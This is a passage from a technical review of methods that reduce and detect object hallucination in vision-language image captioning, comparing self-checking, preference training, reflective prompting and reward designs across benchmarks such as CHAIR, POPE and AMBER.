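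Yang and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether losing general skills makes a model report absent objects. They compared their method with others that combine a base model and its fine-tuned version. One of these, DARE, randomly discards changes made by fine-tuning and scales up the rest. Another, Grafting, keeps only the changes that seem most important for the new task. The table gives the POPE score after training on Flickr30k captions, along with an average of the other seven benchmarks calculated from the paper's figures:

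| Version | LLaVA-1.5-7B, other benchmarks | LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, other benchmarks | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1 | 87.3 | 74.0 | 87.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 50.4 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 83.9 |
| DARE | 43.8 | 85.3 | 64.0 | 86.6 |
| Grafting | 52.0 | 67.9 | 66.0 | 76.0 |

General skill and accuracy about objects can move in opposite directions. Fine-tuning lowered both scores, which by itself would fit the idea that forgetting causes hallucination. But DARE reduced LLaVA's general skills further while returning its POPE score almost to the original level, and Grafting slightly improved general skills while making the POPE score much worse. Qwen2.5-VL-3B shows the same pattern. However, POPE scores may not reflect what a model writes in its captions.

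Evidence from dense captions also makes forgetting an unlikely main cause. In Min and colleagues' tests, adding example captions to a prompt lowered precision without changing any weights. LoRA training on human captions also lowered precision, but training on captions from their own prompting method did not. Forgetting could explain that difference only if the human captions made the models forget much more, which they did not test.

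Forgetting could still cause some of the errors. A captioner that has really lost the ability to read text may guess at a sign that the base model could have read. To find out how often this happens, researchers could take each unsupported detail in a dense caption and ask both versions of the model about it directly:

| Base model's answer | Fine-tuned model's answer | Likely reason for the false detail |
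|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Forgetting, or drift in how the model answers questions |
| Right | Right | The model can make out the detail but did not use it in the caption |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model could never make out the detail |

None of these studies made that comparison. It would be more informative than checking whether self-distillation makes captions more accurate, because self-distillation could improve accuracy even if the model had forgotten nothing. In the earlier car park example, the model cannot count the cars and the training captions say "two" half the time. Suppose the base model gives "several" a probability of 0.8 and splits the remaining 0.2 among the numbers in the same proportions as the captions. With λ = τ = 1, the combined loss is lowest when "several" has a probability of 0.4 and "two" has 0.3. The fine-tuned model would then usually write "several cars",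 which is true. When the cars are easy to count and the captions consistently say "two", "two" would get a probability of at least 0.5, so the model could still state the number. No study described here has tried self-distillation on dense captions.

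## Training and correcting with what the model can verify

A model can often reject a false detail it has just written, as LLaVA-1.5 did when Chen and colleagues asked about the clock it had invented. KnowAda uses similar questions to trim human captions. Developers can also use such questions to correct a model's own captions or to choose which of those captions to train it on.

### The gap between describing and checking

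Chen and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-1.5-7B could detect invented objects in its own captions for 500 COCO images. For every invented object, they asked the model "Is there a/an x in the image?" and deleted the object if the model answered "No". The share of captions with an invented object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 14.3% to 9.3%. The second drop implies that the model answered "No" for roughly 40% of the invented objects.

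This test makes the model look better than it is, because the researchers asked only about objects they already knew were not in the image. A working system has to ask about every object, and it loses any real ones that the model wrongly denies. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) measured that loss. Its system pauses whenever a caption names a new kind of object and asks the model, without showing it the caption, whether the object is in the image. If the object fails the check, the system goes back, blocks the word and has the model continue differently.

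The system ranks objects by the probability of "yes" and rejects a chosen share from the bottom. A fixed threshold would not work, because models differ too much in confidence. To reject 35% of objects, the threshold has to be 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The table shows what these questions achieve alone. It leaves out words that CHAIR miscounts as objects, such as the colour orange:

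| Model | Share of objects rejected | Captions with an invented object | Coverage of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 49.4% | 80.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20% | 29.8% | 76.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50% | 3.2% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 46.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20% | 14.8% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35% | 4.2% | 66.1% |

Rejecting a fifth of the objects lowers coverage by three or four points and removes a large share of the errors. Rejecting more removes nearly all the errors, along with many real objects. At the 20% setting, the captions were at most 3% shorter, so a reader could not tell from their length what had been removed.

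Both models also rejected only 44% to 62% of the objects they had invented, depending on the model and benchmark. They answered "yes" to the rest, often as confidently as they did for real objects. Wang and Lai caught a few more by adding signals from the model's internal vectors. At the 20% setting, this lowered LLaVA's share of captions with an invented object to 28.2% and raised its coverage to 77.8%. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) instead trains a small separate verifier to check objects as the model writes. The verifier cut the share of invented objects on AMBER by 43.6% and kept 99.6% of the coverage, but Wang and Lai note that it needs more than 4,000 labelled examples.

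Some models may not catch their own hallucinations when asked to verify them. In Li and colleagues' POPE experiments, InstructBLIP answered "yes" when asked about every object it had mentioned, so its answers would not have corrected any errors.

How the model is asked to check its caption also matters. Min and colleagues asked eight models to look at the image again and revise their whole caption. This made little difference for most of them and lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's precision from 68.3% to 63.8%. *When to Rethink* (2026) found that how well self-checking works depends on the model's ability and the prompt, and that no single prompt was best across tasks. A question about one object may work better because it leaves out the text that led to the error. When Wang and Lai included the caption with the question, the model became slightly worse at telling real objects from invented ones.

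Describing an image can also help a model check claims about it. Long and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 83.9% of AMBER's yes-or-no questions correctly, and 86.9% when it described the image first. But those questions came from the benchmark, not from claims the model had just made.

### Training on checked captions

Checking every object makes each caption slower to write. Chen and colleagues' method, OSCAR, moves the checks into training:

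1. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence of a caption, and the system discards near-duplicates.
2. The same model judges whether each candidate mentions objects that are not in the image. The probability of "No" is the sentence's process reward.
3. The model completes the caption from each candidate. The complete caption earns an outcome reward of zero if it names an absent object. Otherwise the model scores it from 0 to 1 for logic, fluency and lack of repetition.
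4. A search procedure adds the two rewards, passes the total back to the earlier sentences and chooses which branch to extend next.
5. The system pairs the best complete caption with the worst. It also pairs sentences along the best path with their worst alternatives, if the difference in value is large enough.
6. Training makes the better text in each pair more likely, and the updated model starts again from step 1.

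The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, picks the sentence a that maximises:

Q(s, a) + c × p(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is the caption so far, Q is the value found so far for the sentence, p is the sentence's length-adjusted probability under the model, and c is a constant. N(s) and N(s, a) count the visits to the partial caption and to this continuation. The second term is large for likely sentences that the search has rarely tried, which keeps the search from settling too early on one branch.

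Looking ahead matters because a harmless sentence can lead to a false one. Suppose the candidate "A bicycle leans against a wall" has a process reward of 0.95, and its completion contains no absent objects and earns an outcome reward of 0.8. Its value is the sum, 1.75. Another candidate, "The street has several things to sit on", has a process reward of 0.90, but the model then describes a bench that is not there, so the outcome reward is zero and the value is 0.90.

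Step 6 uses direct preference optimisation. For a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻, the loss is:

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))])

π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under the model as it stood at the start of the round, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the preferred text gains probability relative to the rejected one. Ordinary caption training has no rejected text, so it never shows the model a specific false statement to avoid.

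Some of the supervision comes from COCO's human labels, which software compares with the caption's objects in step 3. These labels contribute a lot. After one round, 32.0% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions contained an invented object, down from 49.0%. The figure was 45.6% without the outcome reward and 44.0% without the model's sentence checks. However, a separate baseline that used the model's checks with a simpler search reached 38.4%, so it is hard to say exactly how much the labels add. Like CHAIR, the labels cover only COCO's object categories.

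Chen and colleagues ran three rounds, each with 120,000 pairs:

| Model | Captions with an invented object, Object HalBench | Captions with an invented object, AMBER | Coverage of objects, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0% | 31.2% | 49.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B after OSCAR | 27.6% | 17.2% | 45.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44.8% | 30.3% | 50.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B after OSCAR | 5.4% | 8.0% | 47.6% |

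Part of OSCAR's improvement comes from mentioning fewer objects, since coverage fell by three or four points. Errors fell by a much larger proportion, but that would also happen if the model just left out the objects it was least confident about, as it mostly did under selective stop supervision. The 7-billion-parameter model's POPE score rose only from 85.87 to 86.22, so OSCAR probably had more effect on what the model mentioned than on what it could recognise.

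Another of their experiments used ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 captions. Only the source of the captions varied:

| Captions used to train LLaVA-1.5-7B | Share of mentioned objects that were invented | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 31.2% |
| Written by Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.2% | 62.7% |
| Written by LLaVA, unchecked | 7.5% | 30.6% |
| Written by LLaVA, selected by OSCAR | 4.5% | 15.4% |

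Training the model on its own unchecked captions changed almost nothing, so the gain came from selecting captions. Longer captions may explain part of the doubling after training on Qwen3-VL-8B's text. The comparison does not include coverage, so it is unclear how much the selected captions taught the model to omit.

### Notes on recurring mistakes

Min and colleagues' method, ReflectCAP, changes the prompt instead of the weights. A model first describes 30 images that have human reference captions. It then compares each description with the image and the reference, lists its errors and omissions, and condenses the lists into at most five rules on what to avoid and five on what to include. One rule for GPT-4.1-mini was "Do not add unsupported details to signs, logos, or symbols."

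For a new image, the model writes one caption with the "avoid" rules and another with the "include" rules. A third call merges them, starting from the first caption, whose counts, colours and positions must not change. The model may add an object from the second caption only if the first lacks it and it can verify the object in the image. Putting both sets of rules into one prompt worked less well, especially for InternVL3.5-4B, whose F1 fell from 64.4 to 57.3 on a sample of 100 images.

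The researchers compared ReflectCAP with CapMAS, which splits a finished caption into single claims, checks each against the image and deletes those that fail. The table gives precision, then coverage:

| Model | Zero-shot | CapMAS | ReflectCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 64.1% / 54.9% | 72.2% / 53.3% | 64.8% / 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 71.9% / 64.0% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 69.9% / 66.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.3% / 69.2% | 79.3% / 68.8% | 77.0% / 71.2% |
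| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.9% / 62.6% | 83.1% / 57.2% | 78.0% / 67.2% |

CapMAS is the better choice if avoiding false statements matters most, although it lowered GPT-4.1-nano's coverage by more than five points. ReflectCAP mainly adds detail and keeps precision about the same. Min and colleagues' estimates for six open models imply that ReflectCAP needs 19% to 62% more computation than a zero-shot caption, and 19% to 36% less than CapMAS. These estimates assume that the system processes the image only once for all three calls. That may be optimistic, because the rules come before the image in the prompt and change how the model processes it.

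A developer can avoid the extra calls by fine-tuning on the captions that ReflectCAP writes. Min and colleagues did this with the same DOCCI images and settings they had used for the human captions:

| Model | Training captions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | None | 64.1% | 54.9% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Human, three passes | 58.2% | 56.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | ReflectCAP, one pass | 68.9% | 61.0% |
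| InternVL3.5-4B | ReflectCAP, three passes | 66.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 68.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Human, three passes | 57.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ReflectCAP, one pass | 71.1% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ReflectCAP, three passes | 69.9% | 63.5% |

Coverage rose along with precision, so neither model improved by describing less. The fine-tuned InternVL3.5-4B did slightly better in one call than the original did in three with the notes. Most of the benefit came in the first pass, and further training raised coverage a little but lowered precision somewhat. The paper implies, but does not state, that each model learned from captions it had written itself. If a stronger model wrote them, the result would be weaker evidence for limiting captions to what a model can see.

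### Rewards for saying true things

Under reinforcement learning, a model can easily score well by saying less. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* reports that using CHAIR as the reward cut object coverage from 71.3% to 20.6%, while rewarding both precision and coverage kept it at 70.2%. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) found that giving each caption a single overall score also led to short, cautious captions that left out more facts.

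Long and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. If the labels cover few objects, most true statements earn nothing. If the whole caption shares one score, a single error also counts against every true statement around it. Their method, SCAPO, therefore scores each part of a sentence separately:

| What the part of the sentence names | Reward |
|---|---|
| Any absent object | −1 |
| No object on the list | −0.1 |
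| Only objects the caption has already named | 0 |
| At least one new object that is present, and none that is absent | +1 |

This reward still encourages some guessing. If an object has a probability p of being present, naming it gives an average reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is higher than the −0.1 for a vague phrase whenever p is above 0.45. With a penalty of −3 for absent objects, the average would be 4p − 3, and naming the object would be better than a vague phrase only when p is above 0.725. A developer who needs cautious captions could raise the penalty, but the captions would probably cover less of the image.

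A separate, larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, supplied the checks by marking each of 160 kinds of object as present or absent in 5,000 COCO images. People then reviewed 30 random images for each kind, and the team revised the instructions and repeated the labelling until a new sample had no errors. A sample of 30 with no errors is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%.

SCAPO needed these labels to raise coverage from 50.5% to 69.6% of the objects on this list. With COCO's sparser labels, coverage reached only 52.0%, so the model mostly learned to name the objects labelled for the reward. On AMBER, SCAPO raised coverage from 64.0% to 73.2% but barely changed the share of invented objects (4.9% to 4.8%).

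An open-ended count of facts supports the claim that SCAPO does not work by making the model state fewer facts. The base model's detailed captions contained 41.6 facts on average, and captions after SCAPO training contained about as many. Training on the same labels with two standard methods, GRPO and DAPO, reduced the average to 31.7 and 24.3. But SCAPO's reward covers only objects, so it does not penalize a wrong colour or count.

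Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues (2026), in *CycleCap*, use a reward that needs neither labels nor reference captions. The model writes eight captions for an image, and an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3, draws a picture from each. The reward R for a caption is the similarity between its picture and the original. Training then favours captions that beat the others for the same image, using:

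A = (R − average R of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

The researchers trained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on about 83,000 COCO images, which took 270 to 430 GPU-hours per model. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's coverage of objects rose from 72.3% to 76.9%, and its score for answering 96 difficult questions without hallucinating rose from 3.78 to 4.09 out of 6. Qwen2-VL-7B improved less, with coverage rising from 77.9% to 79.3% and its score from 3.85 to 4.02. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's captions grew from 176 to 199 tokens, while Qwen2-VL-7B's stayed at about 385.

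CycleCap therefore does not succeed by saying less, but it may not make captions more precise either. Krestenitis and colleagues did not measure the share of false statements in the captions. Their reward also does little to encourage vague captions. In the car park example, the generator still draws some number of cars when the caption says "several cars", and that number will often be wrong. "Two cars" produces the right number in half of the images, so a model that cannot count would still do best by guessing.

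This training does not penalize speculation that hardly affects the picture. After training, for example, Qwen2-VL-7B described a man in a red suit as "possibly a villain or a charismatic leader". The similarity measure also matters. With one that focuses on visual structure, Qwen2-VL-2B's score on CapsBench, a test of whether captions contain enough information to answer questions, fell from 69.7 to 64.1.

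### Training a model to find errors

If a model checks captions poorly, fine-tuning can improve the checking itself. Basak, De and Desarkar (2026), in *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning*, tested this on drone photographs, where objects are small and appear from unusual angles. They used 4,884 training captions in which people had marked the invented words. With LoRA, they trained small models to read an image and its caption and then list the invented words, or write "None". The table gives F1 for the 1,232 test captions, and separately for the roughly half that contain errors:

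| Detector | All captions | Captions with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes "None" | 43.0 | 0 |
| InternVL3-1B, zero-shot | 41.5 | 1.9 |
| InternVL3-1B, fine-tuned | 76.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, zero-shot | 39.8 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuned | 75.2 | 72.2 |
| InternVL3-8B, zero-shot | 49.8 | 14.5 |
| InternVL3-8B, fine-tuned | 79.3 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning, zero-shot | 70.0 | – |

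Even the fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters beat GPT-5.4-mini, and it took 0.06 seconds per caption instead of about 5. Some of the gain must come from learning how the annotators marked errors, because a detection counts only if it matches their marking. The detectors may also have learned which words are usually false. Trucks, cars and handbags are among the most commonly hallucinated objects in this dataset, and a model could flag "handbag" in the caption of a drone photograph without using the image. Running the detectors without the images would show how much of their accuracy depends on vision, but the researchers did not report such a test.

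A second model, with no extra training, then edits the caption. Using the fine-tuned InternVL3-8B's list of suspect words, Gemma-4-26B-A4B reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 47.9% to 19.7% when it had the image and to 19.5% when it did not. CHAIR scores the two almost equally because it gives no credit for replacing a wrong word with the right one. In one example, the caption called an auto-rickshaw a car. The editors that saw the image replaced "car" with "auto-rickshaw", while the text-only editors deleted the word. Access to the image can therefore let an editor correct an error instead of only removing it.

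Two students compared 100 original captions with corrections by a smaller Gemma model. They found the corrected version less hallucinated in 80 cases and more hallucinated in one. The paper calls the sample random, but its appendix indicates that the detector had flagged an error in all 100 captions, so the result applies only to flagged captions. When a caption contained more than one invented word, the detector found all of them only 40% of the time.

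### What checking cannot supply

A model cannot verify details it cannot detect. If it answers "yes" when asked whether an invented object is present, OSCAR's process reward will favour the false sentence, and only the human labels can reveal the error. This is a particular concern in specialist fields. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that medical vision-language models often accept wrong answers, and that when the same model generates and checks an answer, its errors in the two tasks tend to match. A different model can avoid repeating those errors, but only if it can detect the relevant detail. No checker can confirm from a single scan that a heart is "unchanged", so report cleaning or earlier scans are still necessary.

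Most of these checks also test only whether an object is present, not its number, position or colour. A model that miscounts while writing a caption may well miscount again while checking it. In ReflectCAP, the model that falsely placed a chicken above a goat's head was also responsible for verifying that detail before adding it. Min and colleagues suggest using a separate verifier at that step.

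Captions that a model generates itself may also lack the terms the task needs. For example, the base model in the 3D-printing study mistook the printer's nozzle for a funnel. Training it on the most accurate of many such captions would never teach it to report a flow rate. Self-distillation has a similar limit because it keeps the model close to its original outputs.

ReflectCAP avoids this partly by drawing its notes from human references. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 30 fashion photographs with captions by professional stylists. For a leather jacket, the zero-shot caption mentioned "multiple zippers and buttons", while the ReflectCAP caption described an asymmetrical front zip and shoulder epaulets. Min and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of these captions.

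The fashion notes also show that the model can start guessing again when it uses fashion vocabulary. Some notes include instructions to give fabric, pattern and fit "exactly as given" or "exactly as described", although the model has no stylist's description when it captions a new image. For one black blazer, it wrote that the fabric was "likely wool or a wool blend" and, in the same sentence, that no texture was visible.
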